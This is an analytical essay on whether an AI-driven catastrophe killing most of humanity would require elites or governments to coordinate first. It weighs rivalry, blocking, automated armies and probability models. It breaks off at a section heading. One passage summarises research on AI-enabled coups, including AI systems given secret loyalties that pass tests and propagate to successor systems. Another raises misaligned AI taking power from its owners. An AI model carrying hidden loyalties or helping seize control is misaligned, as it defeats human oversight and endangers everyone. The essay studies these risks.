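# Whether an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity would require elites or governments to agree beforehand

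## The claim, and the questions to put to each case

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to the deaths of most people alive. They disagree about how this could happen, including whether the people who run states, armies and large companies would have to agree on it first. If they would, then the rivalry between the United States and China, often cited as a reason to worry about AI, might help prevent the catastrophe by making agreement harder.

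The question came up in June 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum whose users have long argued about AI. A user had offered a small bounty for serious engagement with *asymmetric AI risk*, the risk that a few people who control obedient AI use it to kill most other people and survive themselves. One commenter rated this risk about as high as the risk from *misaligned AI*, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The commenter thought the risk depended mainly on whether global elites generally cooperate or compete. Cooperation would make the killing much more likely, but the commenter judged that elites mostly compete, so some major nation would object or choose a different course.

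The commenter offered no evidence for that judgement, though a lot depends on it. Testing it also requires some definitions. *Elites* are the few people who control a state, its armed forces or its largest companies, and the elites of different countries may be rivals. A *great power* is a state strong enough that others cannot easily coerce it, today mainly the United States and China. *Prior coordination* means an agreement, an alliance or a single chain of command among elites or governments that exists before the harm begins; a coalition that forms halfway through a war does not count. A *catastrophe* is an event or process that kills more than half of humanity, and *extinction* is a catastrophe that nobody survives.

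Less is needed to support the claim that AI could kill more than half of humanity than the claim that it could cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence. They point out that anyone who claims extinction is possible has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail, even though people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances. The claim about a lesser catastrophe still requires an account of how some initial failure or decision would lead to billions of deaths.

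### Three claims that sound alike

"Elites would have to coordinate" can mean at least three things:

1. The necessity claim: AI cannot kill most of humanity unless elites or governments coordinate first.
2. The blocking claim: rivalry lowers the risk, because some major power would object, resist or act differently. Put the other way round, coordination makes the harm likelier.
3. The prevention claim: governments must coordinate in order to prevent the harm.

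The LessWrong commenter made the blocking claim, which is easily mistaken for the much stronger necessity claim. One credible route to catastrophe that required no agreement among elites would refute the necessity claim but leave the blocking and prevention claims open. Similarly, forest fires can start without arson, but arsonists still make a difference and districts still need a fire service.

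Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step of a credible route needs its own argument, since evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole. A story in which a lone company builds a terrible weapon does not refute the claim until someone explains why the weapon works, why the harm spreads and why nobody stops it in time.

The racing claim, which opposes the blocking claim, is that rivalry raises the risk because each power does dangerous things for fear of falling behind. Companies can reason this way too. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because he believes it would happen even without him.

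The blocking claim and the prevention claim can both be true because they concern different agreements. The blocking claim concerns an agreement among owners or rulers to kill people or let them die. The prevention claim concerns an agreement among governments not to build certain systems or not to use certain weapons. Elites might be too divided to reach either agreement.

Writers on AI sometimes assume the prevention claim without arguing for it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines whether states would keep to an agreement on AI, starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That figure already allows for the possibility that states coordinate, so the paper doubles it to 10% for a world in which they do not. At that level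 of risk, a state that values winning the race at one and a half times the cooperative outcome would need odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of winning before defection looked rational. But the 10% is a guess, and it assumes the disputed point that coordination would reduce the risk.

### Who intends the killing

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman sort cases of *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intends it. Their list does not presuppose whether elites or governments must agree beforehand. The five categories are unintentional omnicide and omnicide intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by AI systems themselves. Every possible case fits at least one category, and Critch and Tsimerman put each case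 in the first one that fits, in the order given here.

They apply the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who kills bystanders while murdering a target has murdered the bystanders too. So if a government sets out to kill an enemy's population and thereby starts a war that kills nearly everyone on both sides, they classify the case under states, even though no government wanted that result. They also leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, so their taxonomy does not cover a ruling group that lets the rest of humanity die out by preventing births.

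None of the five categories requires rival governments to share an intention, and the example Critch and Tsimerman give for states is a war between them. This counts only slightly against the claim that prior agreement is necessary, because intent and agreement are different. An intended catastrophe might take only a single order, while an unintended one might still depend on hundreds of agreements to build AI systems, deploy them and ignore the risks.

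Another typology is more useful for seeing who must act, as opposed to who must want the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) asks what kinds of technology would devastate civilisation by default. It sets a lower bar for devastation than this report sets for catastrophe, since the death of 15% of the world's population is enough. A technology might be so destructive and so easy to use that some small group will use it. It might give a few powerful actors both the means of mass destruction and a reason to use them, such as a decisive advantage for whoever strikes first. It might give a great many minor actors a reason to do slightly harmful things that add up. Or it might carry a hidden danger that nobody spots until too late. Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology remains to be discovered. But the damage does not begin with an agreement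 in any of these situations, and his proposed remedies, far stronger policing and global governance, amount to a version of the prevention claim.

Critch and Tsimerman note that human survival requires closing all five of the routes to catastrophe they describe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues against hurrying towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), adds that the routes may be anti-correlated. If it turned out that misaligned AI could not realistically take over, catastrophic misuse by the people who control AI might become more probable.

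### All of them, or any of them

The risk depends heavily on how many powers must take part. Suppose there are $n$ powers, each independently willing to act within some period with probability $p$. If all must join, the risk is $p^n$. If any one of them can do it alone, the risk is $1-(1-p)^n$, since $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that none acts.

To model the blocking claim, let $b$ be the probability that any given rival stops an attempt. An attempt succeeds only if all $n-1$ rivals fail to stop it, so a given power tries and succeeds with probability $p(1-b)^{n-1}$. The risk that at least one power succeeds is $1-[1-p(1-b)^{n-1}]^n$.

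Take five powers, $p = 0.02$ and $b = 0.3$. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured either quantity.

| What the harm requires | Formula | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| All must join | $p^n$ | about 3 in a billion |
| One suffices | $1-(1-p)^n$ | 9.6% |
| One suffices, but each rival may block it | $1-[1-p(1-b)^{n-1}]^n$ | 2.4% |

The strictest form of the necessity claim corresponds to the top row. If the claim is false, the risk can be about thirty million times larger with the same powers and the same willingness. In an intermediate case, where a plan needed any two of the five powers, the risk would be about 0.4%.

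Blocking removes three quarters of the risk in the middle row, but the remaining risk is far higher than in the top row. To match the top row, each rival would have to stop about 98.7% of the attempts made by any other.

Whether rivalry lowers the risk also depends on what one compares it with. Suppose the five powers merged into one bloc, no more willing to kill than any single power had been. Nobody outside could block it, so the risk would be $p$, or 2%, which is slightly *less* than the 2.4% for five rivals who block one another. Each additional rival is both another possible blocker and another possible killer. With five powers, rivalry lowers the risk only if $b$ is above roughly a third, and with two powers only if it is above roughly a half. The blocking claim could still be right, because rivals might block well, or because a united bloc with nobody to answer to might be more willing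 to kill than separate powers would be. But the fact that elites compete is not enough to show it.

The risk also depends on how long each power stays dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a mathematical model of a contest between AI developers, takes the "one suffices" structure as its base case, in which each player may independently cause a disaster, whoever wins. In an alternate version, only the winner can cause one, so the total risk is an average of the players' individual risks, weighted by their chances of winning. With five players at 2% each, the total risk is 9.6% in the base case and 2% in the alternate version. Adding competitors therefore does not by itself raise the risk if the losers can no longer cause a disaster.

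### The unilateralist's curse

The formula for the case in which one agent suffices has been used outside AI. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies it to situations in which any agent in a group can launch an initiative alone. In the model, every agent wants the common good and the initiative is in fact harmful, but each agent estimates its value with a random error. Here $p$ is the chance that one agent's error is large enough to make the initiative look good. As the group grows, it becomes nearly certain that at least one agent will misjudge the initiative and go ahead.

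The chance that someone acts rises quickly with the number of agents. If an action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in the agents' estimates, a single agent goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about one half. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of twenty advanced nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and cools the climate for the whole world.

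Nobody in this model is malicious or even biased. Well-meaning governments that each decide alone can still cause a catastrophe by honest error, which counts against the view that one would require a conspiracy. Real powers also have worse motives, and the formula works the same way whether $p$ comes from error, bad motives or both.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it often applies. He thinks one city is very unlikely to start a geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world, because countries have built institutions for long and tedious negotiation, and those institutions also restrain lone actors. In the terms used above, he thinks $b$ is usually high. But he makes exceptions for extreme and rare dangers, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories.

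The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a different objection, that people who acted alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, have often done great good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their remedy, which is for individuals to defer more to the group. The objection is a fair warning against general conformity, but it has little force where the lone act would kill most of humanity. It also gives the blocking claim some support, since a government or an officer who refuses to go along is acting unilaterally too.

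The curse works in reverse when an outcome needs everyone's agreement, because any one party can then block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a catastrophe required every power to agree, $p^n$ would make it less likely as the number of powers grew. But if one power could cause the harm alone, every power would have to refrain, and the same arithmetic would work against prevention. If five governments each had a 90% chance of keeping to a ban, independently of one another, the chance that all five would keep it would be only 59%.

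### When the choices depend on one another

All three formulas assume that each power chooses independently of the others. This is the model's weakest assumption, because great powers watch each other constantly. The error it causes is larger in some cases than in others.

If each of the five powers still has $p = 0.02$ but their decisions can depend on one another in any way, the chance that all five are willing at once can lie anywhere between zero and 2%. It reaches 2% when all five are willing in exactly the same circumstances. The chance that at least one is willing lies between 2% and 10%. The 9.6% can therefore be too high by a factor of about five, and the 3 in a billion can be too low by a factor of about six million. Someone who takes comfort from the necessity claim needs the claim to be true and the powers to decide independently.

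Blocking is vulnerable in the same way. If whatever blinds one rival also blinds the others, four rivals provide no more protection than one, and the 2.4% rises to 6.8%. Such common causes are plausible. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared AI models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions.

Powers also react to each other, so $p$ is not fixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats each state's policy as a best response to its rival's. When both states fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, both race, even if both acknowledge that a mutual race will probably end in ruin. This is a simple version of the racing claim. If rivalry pushed $p$ from 2% to 5% in the worked example, with blocking unchanged, the risk would rise from 2.4% to 5.9%. In the same analysis, a frontrunner that fears catastrophe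 and is likely to win anyway can choose to pause.

A power might also be more careful, for a subtler reason, when others could act too. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that an agent's choice to act matters only if nobody else acts. In that case the others have probably judged the idea to be bad, and a rational agent should take that into account before deciding. If fifteen agents have impressions that are right 75% of the time and simply follow them, the chance that at least one launches a harmful project is about 99%. If they reason about the others, they act on a favourable impression only about 15% of the time, and the chance of a launch falls to around 43%. That is a large improvement but still a poor result. It also requires that everyone wants the same thing, and great powers in a crisis do not.

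### Four questions for every case

The formulas cannot give values for $p$ or $b$, but scenarios and historical cases can at least show what those quantities consist of and which of the three structures fits. The same questions apply to a war, a famine or an imagined AI takeover.

1. Who had to agree? The answer is the smallest group whose consent the harm required, and it may include soldiers, engineers and officials as well as rulers. If one government was enough, or nobody's consent was needed, the necessity claim fails for that case.
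2. Who could have stopped it, and did they? To block an attempt, a rival has to notice in time, have the means to intervene and choose to use them. Give each of those a two-in-three chance and $b$ comes out at about 0.3.
3. Did rivalry raise or lower the harm? It may do both in a single case, if fear of an enemy drives a government to a dangerous act and the same enemy then cuts the act short.
4. Would more coordination have helped? That depends on who would have coordinated, and on what.

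The last question needs care because an agreement would have prevented some disasters but not others. Bostrom has a pair of examples that show the difference. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of destroying the world, which ten more years of study could have resolved. The leaders of the American bomb project might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. An enforceable agreement between the two sides would have removed their reason to hurry.

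The other example is a real event, the Castle Bravo test of 1954. American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. If a similar mistake had hidden something lethal to the whole planet, governments could have all agreed to run the test together and been just as wrong.

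## A small group of owners with automated armies

Agreement among elites matters more for asymmetric AI risk than for any other route to catastrophe. In this scenario, a small group controls factories and weapons that run without workers or soldiers. No AI rebels, and no war escalates out of control. Only the group's own reluctance or another party with comparable force could prevent the killing, and the blocking claim relies on the other party.

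### Why mass killing has needed many people

The person who offered the LessWrong bounty posts there as YonatanK and calls the outcome "populectomy". The argument on the website *Populectomy.ai* and in YonatanK's comments runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing a great many people has required many other people who were willing to help.
2. Those helpers do not want to be killed themselves, so anyone planning to eliminate rivals has had to stay on good terms with a large number of allies.
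3. Cooperation has therefore usually paid better than elimination, and large-scale civilisation depends on that.
4. Automated weapons remove the need for helpers, and automated production removes the need for workers.
5. The people who control the machines then have the means to eliminate everyone else and little reason to keep them, so mass civilisation should be expected to end.

YonatanK contrasts this with *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence over economies and states as AI replaces the human work they depended on. Both arguments assume that institutions treat people well partly because people are useful. But YonatanK expects the owners to kill people who are no longer useful, so no disempowered population would remain.

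YonatanK thinks the AI in this scenario could fall well short of artificial general intelligence, because the killing is the hard part and the Earth easily supports small human populations. The LessWrong commenter who made the blocking claim similarly imagined specialised systems, with roughly the instincts of insects, running everything from the mine to the robot factory. YonatanK compares misaligned AI to the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and asymmetric AI risk to a bomb that works as designed and lands on your city.

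The first two steps are plausible, but they concern the killing itself. Before that, people still have to design the weapons, build the factories and hand over control of them. Thousands of engineers and officials might do that work for ordinary reasons, such as defending the country, without any of them agreeing to kill anyone. Automation therefore moves people's chance to refuse earlier, when there seems to be little reason to.

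The last step is much weaker. A person who no longer needs others, and could kill them, may still have no wish to.

### Whom a ruler has to keep content

*Selectorate theory* explains why rulers look after some people and neglect others. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone who has a say, at least in principle, in choosing the ruler. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. It may contain tens of millions of voters in a large democracy and a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship.

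Suppose a ruler has \$10 billion to reward the coalition. If the coalition has 10 million members, each can receive only \$1,000, and the ruler will probably buy more support with roads and hospitals, which benefit everybody. If it has 1,000 members, each can receive \$10 million, and private rewards work very well.

Loyalty depends on the coalition's share of the selectorate. In a selectorate of $S$ people, someone who helps a challenger into power has roughly a $W/S$ chance of a place in the new coalition. When the ruler needs 1,000 people out of a possible million, that chance is one in a thousand, so coalition members have a strong reason to stay loyal.

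People outside the coalition still matter to a ruler who lives off their taxes and their work. An automated army would shrink the coalition, and an automated economy would end the ruler's dependence on taxpayers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) develops the economic half of this argument. European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power partly because riots and strikes threatened production. Even a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. The family sells nothing and pays no wages, so the state has no transactions to tax. At the extreme, AI and robots serve a tiny elite in what Carvalho calls palace households, and the rest of humanity has been eliminated.

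Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Selectorate theory does not make it the expected outcome either. Under the theory, a ruler has a reason to stop spending on people who are no longer needed, but not to hunt them down. The loss of that spending would be deadly if they had no other source of food.

### Frase's exterminism

Peter Frase gave a reason in *Four Futures*, a 2012 essay in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. He assumes that machines do all necessary work and asks what kind of society would follow. His answer depends on whether resources are abundant or scarce and on whether people are equal or ruled by an elite. He calls the outcome with scarce resources and a ruling elite *exterminism*.

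Frase took the word "exterminism" from the historian E. P. Thompson, who used it in 1980 to describe how the arms establishments of the two Cold War blocs were pushing the world towards nuclear annihilation. Thompson saw the danger in the rivalry between the blocs. Frase applied the word to the relation between rich and poor, which does not obviously involve a foreign rival.

Frase argues that under capitalism, owners and workers have opposed interests but depend on each other. Once robots do the work, the poor have nothing to offer the rich but can still threaten to take their property. The rich can try to buy them off, but each concession may encourage larger demands. The rich can also retreat behind walls and hire guards, but then they have to hold the poor back for ever. Frase concludes that killing the poor may come to look like the permanent solution. In the later book version, as Szetela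 quotes it, the poor have become "merely a danger and an inconvenience".

A Commonweal review compares this world with *The Hunger Games*, in which the ruling Capitol is cruel to the districts but still needs their labour. The reviewed book also borrows an example from the economist Wassily Leontief, which Oxfam's *Book Review* recounts. The United States had 21.5 million horses in 1900 but only 3 million in 1960, after engines had taken over their work. Sixty years is much longer than a horse lives, so owners could have brought about most of this fall by breeding fewer horses rather than killing them. An elite that wanted fewer people could likewise wait for birth rates to fall. That might be a terrible policy, but it need not kill anyone, so it would not count as a catastrophe in the sense used here.

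Frase calls the four futures ideal types and does not predict any of them. Exterminism also requires scarcity, which many people expect AI to relieve. Supporting everyone at three dollars a day each would cost about \$9 trillion a year, roughly 8% of world output. If AI multiplied output a hundredfold, the same support would take less than a thousandth of it, and a few generous owners could pay for everyone. But land and energy might stay scarce even if manufactured goods became cheap. Norway became rich from oil, which needs few workers, and remained a democracy with a large welfare state. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government still depended on its citizens for almost everything else.

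Fear may be a better motive than cost, but owners whose machines could kill billions of people at little risk could also protect themselves from those people. The poor would be frightening mainly if they too had dangerous technology, and then the owners would be less dominant. Frase's argument works best if the owners are strong enough to defeat the poor but still feel threatened by them.

YonatanK suggests that the owners might fear one another instead. Groups competing to build stronger AI might all see that the next system could escape their control, yet none could safely stop while the others continued. A group that eliminated its rivals could stop. This extends the racing claim by making competition the motive for killing. It explains why a group would attack its competitors, who might number a few thousand, but does much less to explain why it would kill the other eight billion people.

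### Disarming rivals before exterminating them

Mitchell Porter, who replied to the bounty, thinks people who rise to the top of great powers can contemplate terrible acts but generally do not want to kill everyone. Porter thinks that with an overwhelming advantage, they would be more likely to strip other nations of high technology permanently, even if that left the rest of the world living as peasants. Porter also considers a genocide or a war fought with AI more likely than the near-extermination of humanity.

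This seems right about motives. A ruler who wants security can get most of it by disarming other people, and exterminating them adds considerable risk and horror for little gain. But the argument is less reassuring about deaths. About half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and the ammonia used to make it is also used to make explosives. A victor who dismantled foreign chip factories might kill few people directly, but also dismantling the chemical industry to prevent explosives production could unintentionally starve billions.

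Porter mentions Vernor Vinge's novel *The Peace War*, in which a clique from an American weapons laboratory uses a new invention to disable the armed forces of both superpowers. Plagues then kill most of humanity, and the clique keeps a monopoly on advanced technology so nobody can destroy the world again. The book leaves open whether the clique released the plagues. YonatanK replied that novels need conflict, which makes their tyrants more oppressive than rational ones would be. The clique's members think the world is unsafe in anybody else's hands, which is a more believable motive than greed or hatred, but a novel is no evidence that anyone would act this way.

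### Taking control of one state

Before owners can turn a state's machines on its people, they have to control the state. The usual obstacle is that a coup needs soldiers who will obey it and officials who will keep the government running. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote it for the research organisation Forethought, examine how AI could remove that obstacle. The three mechanisms they describe can also work together:

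- **Singular loyalty.** A head of government, or another leader with authority over AI systems, makes them obey one person instead of the law or the institution. Human soldiers might refuse an order to fire on a parliament, but these systems would not.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone with access to the development of an AI gives it a hidden allegiance. It behaves normally in tests and in its ordinary work until the person it serves needs it. If it helps build later systems, it may pass the allegiance on.
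- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or a government have the use of AI far better than anyone else's. It gives them something like an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and weapons engineers, and they do not have to recruit or persuade any of them.

The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast episode with Davidson, gives about a 10% chance of such a coup over the next thirty years. This is one informed guess, and it covers only the seizure of power. The chance that the new rulers would then kill most of the population must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

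Such a coup does not require a foreign government's consent. The people who could prevent it are mostly inside the country: judges, legislators, officers who still command human troops, and employees who could notice that an AI system was serving the wrong person. A foreign intelligence service might also detect the plot, but it could have reasons to keep quiet, and the coup may be over before anyone abroad can respond.

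Rivalry between states may make a coup easier. Carvalho expects competition with other countries to push governments into regulating AI companies lightly and giving them protection from the security services. In this scenario, the companies and the state then merge into a secretive complex that buys up or dominates much of the rest of the economy. A small group that captured the complex would control much of the economy as well as the government. A rival country might object to what the group did later, even though competition with that country had helped make it possible.

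Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and that several bodies share access to the most capable ones. Those measures need coordination, but most of it could happen within one country.

### How many people one state could kill

A group that controlled a state and its automated forces would not need foreign permission to kill people within its borders. Governments have killed millions of their own citizens without such permission, and if the state had nuclear weapons, foreign governments would be even more reluctant to intervene. The claim that others would block such a group is therefore weakest for killing within its own borders.

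But no state contains close to half of humanity. The figures below are United Nations estimates for 2025, when the world had about 8.23 billion people.

| State | Population (millions) | Share of humanity | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| China | 1,416 | 17.2% | 35.0% |
| United States | 347 | 4.2% | 39.2% |
| Indonesia | 286 | 3.5% | 42.7% |
| Pakistan | 255 | 3.1% | 45.8% |
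| Nigeria | 238 | 2.9% | 48.7% |
| Brazil | 213 | 2.6% | 51.2% |

If the American and Chinese governments each killed everyone in their own countries, more than three quarters of humanity would survive. At least seven governments would have to kill their entire populations for more than half of humanity to die through domestic killing alone. If each spared a tenth of its people, it would take ten governments.

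The governments would not have to agree on this beforehand, because each might make the same decision on its own once AI had made its people unnecessary. If seven governments acted independently, each with the 2% chance used in the earlier examples, the probability that all seven would do it is about one in 800 billion. Common causes could make that probability much higher, but the scenario would still be strange. Several of these states are poor and do not build advanced AI or robots, so their rulers would have to import an automated army from a foreign supplier, which could block the plan by refusing.

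A massacre within one country could be the worst crime in history and still leave most of the world's population alive. To kill more than half of humanity, the group would have to attack people in other countries, and other states would then have the strongest possible reason to resist.

### A decisive lead in place of foreign agreement

The group would not need other powers to agree if those powers were unable to stop it. In the earlier formulas, the probability $b$ that a given rival blocks an attempt would fall to nearly zero. Bostrom calls this position a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

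Porter doubts that anyone would get a decisive lead. He argues that so far a rival has always been close behind the leader, or several powers have been evenly matched, so nobody has been in a position to consider what to do with a defenceless world. But he allows that AI might be the exception.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a country could gain such a lead through economic growth alone. When countries grow at the same constant percentage, their relative sizes never change. But suppose that AI and robots can do all the work, so that a country can turn its output into more workers. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

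$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is the size of the economy at the start, $t$ is time and $k$ sets the speed. At every moment the growth rate is $kY$, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

A moderate lead then becomes an enormous one. Suppose two rival blocs that do not trade with each other have 60% and 40% of world output. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5 times, and the larger's share has risen to 86%. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%. Real economies would hit physical limits long before the equation's output became infinite, but the gap could become decisive before they reached those limits.

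A country with 25% of world output, roughly the American share, could not outgrow the others if they traded among themselves and grew together as a larger bloc. It would have to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a single country could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

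Copying is a more serious difficulty. A country that lags behind can adopt what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, built on training techniques that American companies had developed. Competing American firms would also want to sell their AI's services abroad. In Forethought's example, an AI teaches German factory workers to build advanced robots, and the robots end up in Germany. To prevent this, the leader would have to forbid many profitable sales, guard its research and accept slower growth for a time. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop the copying.

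A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong objects that leaks and spying happen at ordinary human speed. If a country were making progress at a hundred times the normal rate, a rival that took two years to copy its work would be behind by two hundred years of normal progress. The objection is strong if the rival relies on human spies and engineers. A rival with capable AI of its own could copy faster too, so the outcome depends on how far behind it was when the acceleration began.

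Carvalho considers the case in which advanced AI becomes cheap to build and run anywhere. Every country could then have its own, and no company or government could coerce others by cutting off access. This would be the best case for the blocking claim. But it would not make ordinary people useful to their rulers again, because Carvalho thinks AI could end the dependence between classes no matter how many companies supplied it.

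An economic lead also has to become a military one to serve this purpose. Forethought deliberately leaves aside whether other countries would attack the leader to stop it from pulling ahead, and those with nuclear weapons would have some time to decide. An economic lead might become a military one in space, for example. In a later podcast, Forethought discusses the possibility that SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. The participants ask whether the country could then use orbiting interceptors to help lock its rivals out of space, and how the rivals might fight back, for instance by jamming.

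Coordination is still necessary despite the lead. According to Forethought, American firms would by default spread the technology while competing for customers. The most likely way to stop them is for the United States and its allies to agree to extend their export controls on AI chips. Alternatively, a small group could stage a coup and use obedient AI to direct the whole economy. Both scenarios involve prior coordination, through an alliance in the first and a single chain of command in the second. A catastrophe by this route therefore does not require rival great powers to agree with one another, but some elite group must still act together before the killing begins.

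An alliance that holds its rivals down may create a power that nobody can block, even if its reasons have nothing to do with killing anyone. An agreement that gave several states access to the same AI would preserve states able to block such a power. Carvalho favours a policy of that kind and recommends that countries develop their own AI systems and strengthen competition policy at home.

### Whether the elite would stay together

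Most members of today's elites owe their position to being useful to somebody. A general matters because soldiers follow orders, and an executive matters because a company needs managing. If AI can do both their work and their subordinates' work, they are as dispensable as the people below them. The story so far overlooks this because it treats "the elite" as a fixed group with a common interest.

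Owning shares might offer little protection. A shareholder's claim has value only while courts and police enforce it, and people who controlled the police robots could ignore it. The elite might therefore end up much smaller than it began, with control of the machines mattering more than wealth.

Forethought describes a version of this problem in which a hundred people control equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc that leaves the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. If every round left a bare majority, the group would shrink from 100 to 51, 26, 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2.

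People who foresaw this might refuse to begin, but foresight would not protect all of them. Suppose that the larger side always wins, that everyone has equal power, and that nobody joins a purge that would later lead to their own removal. Two people are then safe from each other because neither is a majority. In a group of three, two can remove the third. A group of four is safe because any three who removed the fourth would next have to remove one of their own, and the likely victim would refuse to join the first purge. By the same reasoning, the stable group sizes are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on. Out of a hundred farsighted people, 64 could remove the other 36 and then stop.

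Real elites are neither equal nor so logical, and Forethought gives several reasons why a group might hold together anyway. Its members might share an ideology, or a government might prevent part of the country from breaking away. The members might also use AI to make commitments that nobody could break, which would make a lasting conspiracy easier, but rival governments could use the same technology to make a treaty binding.

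The instability gives people inside the elite a reason to resist early, while they are still needed. Selectorate theory likewise implies that a coalition member who expects the ruler to need far fewer supporters next year should be wary of helping to automate. The instability also gives ambitious people a reason to strike before somebody else does. If the group shrinks, agreement becomes easier to reach, because a plan that needs a thousand people's consent is likely to leak or meet with refusals. Once only one person's consent is needed, the plan cannot fail for lack of agreement.

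That person would be relying entirely on AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could easily take power. Porter expects even successful owners to be dominated by their own AI before long, because AI that can act on its own tends to lead to superintelligence, which would then do most of the ruling. If so, a few people could use obedient AI against everyone else only for a short time. They would have to hand over weapons and factories quickly, with little time to check whether the AI was obedient.

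## States that stop supporting their own people in order to compete

For killing within national borders to cause the catastrophe, at least seven governments would have to make the same choice at about the same time, which seems unlikely unless they share a reason. Competition between states could give them one. A government that feared conquest and no longer needed its people's work might stop paying for their food and housing so that it could build more weapons. Its rivals might do the same for fear of falling behind, without any agreement between them and without any of them wanting the deaths.

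*Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, sets out this version of the racing claim. It assumes neither superintelligence nor AI that disobeys its creators. It has seven premises:

1. A nation's global power comes from military strength and international trade.
2. Military strength and trade both take labour and resources.
3. A government that kills its own people has less labour.
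4. Most capital and most supply chains now serve human needs, such as food, housing and health care.
5. AI will take over most human work.
6. Governments can redirect the resources that sustain their people to arms, industry and exports.
7. Nations compete for power, and one with a many-fold advantage can dominate or overrun the rest.

The author argues that feeding and housing people has until now made a nation more powerful, because they supply its labor. Once machines do the work, that spending will no longer add to its power. A government that killed its people could shift the resources that had served them, which make up most of the economy, to military use, and the author expects this to increase its power many times over. Other states might want to stop the first government to do this, but they would have to attack a nuclear power based on a forecast. The author concludes that every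 nation will either kill its population or fall to one that has. In a reply to a commenter, the author expects most people to lose their land and starve, and suggests that drones or viruses could be used against those who resist.

### Where the premises are weak

Armies and exports clearly require labour, and a government that kills its workers has fewer of them. The argument is weaker on trade. The author expects a nation that stops feeding its own people to export the food, but the buyers would live in countries that had kept their people alive, and those countries could refuse to buy. As more nations stopped feeding their people, the market would disappear.

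Automating most work would not be enough either. If people still did a tenth of it, including some essential repairs to power stations, a government that starved them would lose the power stations. A state would start to gain from killing its people only when machines could do practically everything, including building and repairing other machines. Fast growth might begin much earlier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites economic models in which output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can perform 30–40% of economically valuable tasks. States could therefore still need people during years of very fast growth, and by the end of those years, supporting their people might take a much smaller share of output.

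Redirecting resources also takes time. A state could not quickly convert a block of flats into a chip factory, although it could redirect the building's electricity to one. An economy growing by a third each year would probably add new capacity faster than it could convert existing capacity.

The argument also assumes that a nation seeks power whatever happens to its people. But rulers have families, followers and often a country they are proud of. The reply would presumably be that their wishes hardly matter, because competition removes rulers who refuse to do what it rewards. The strength of that reply depends on how large a competitive advantage a state gains when it stops supporting its people.

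### How much of a lead a state would gain

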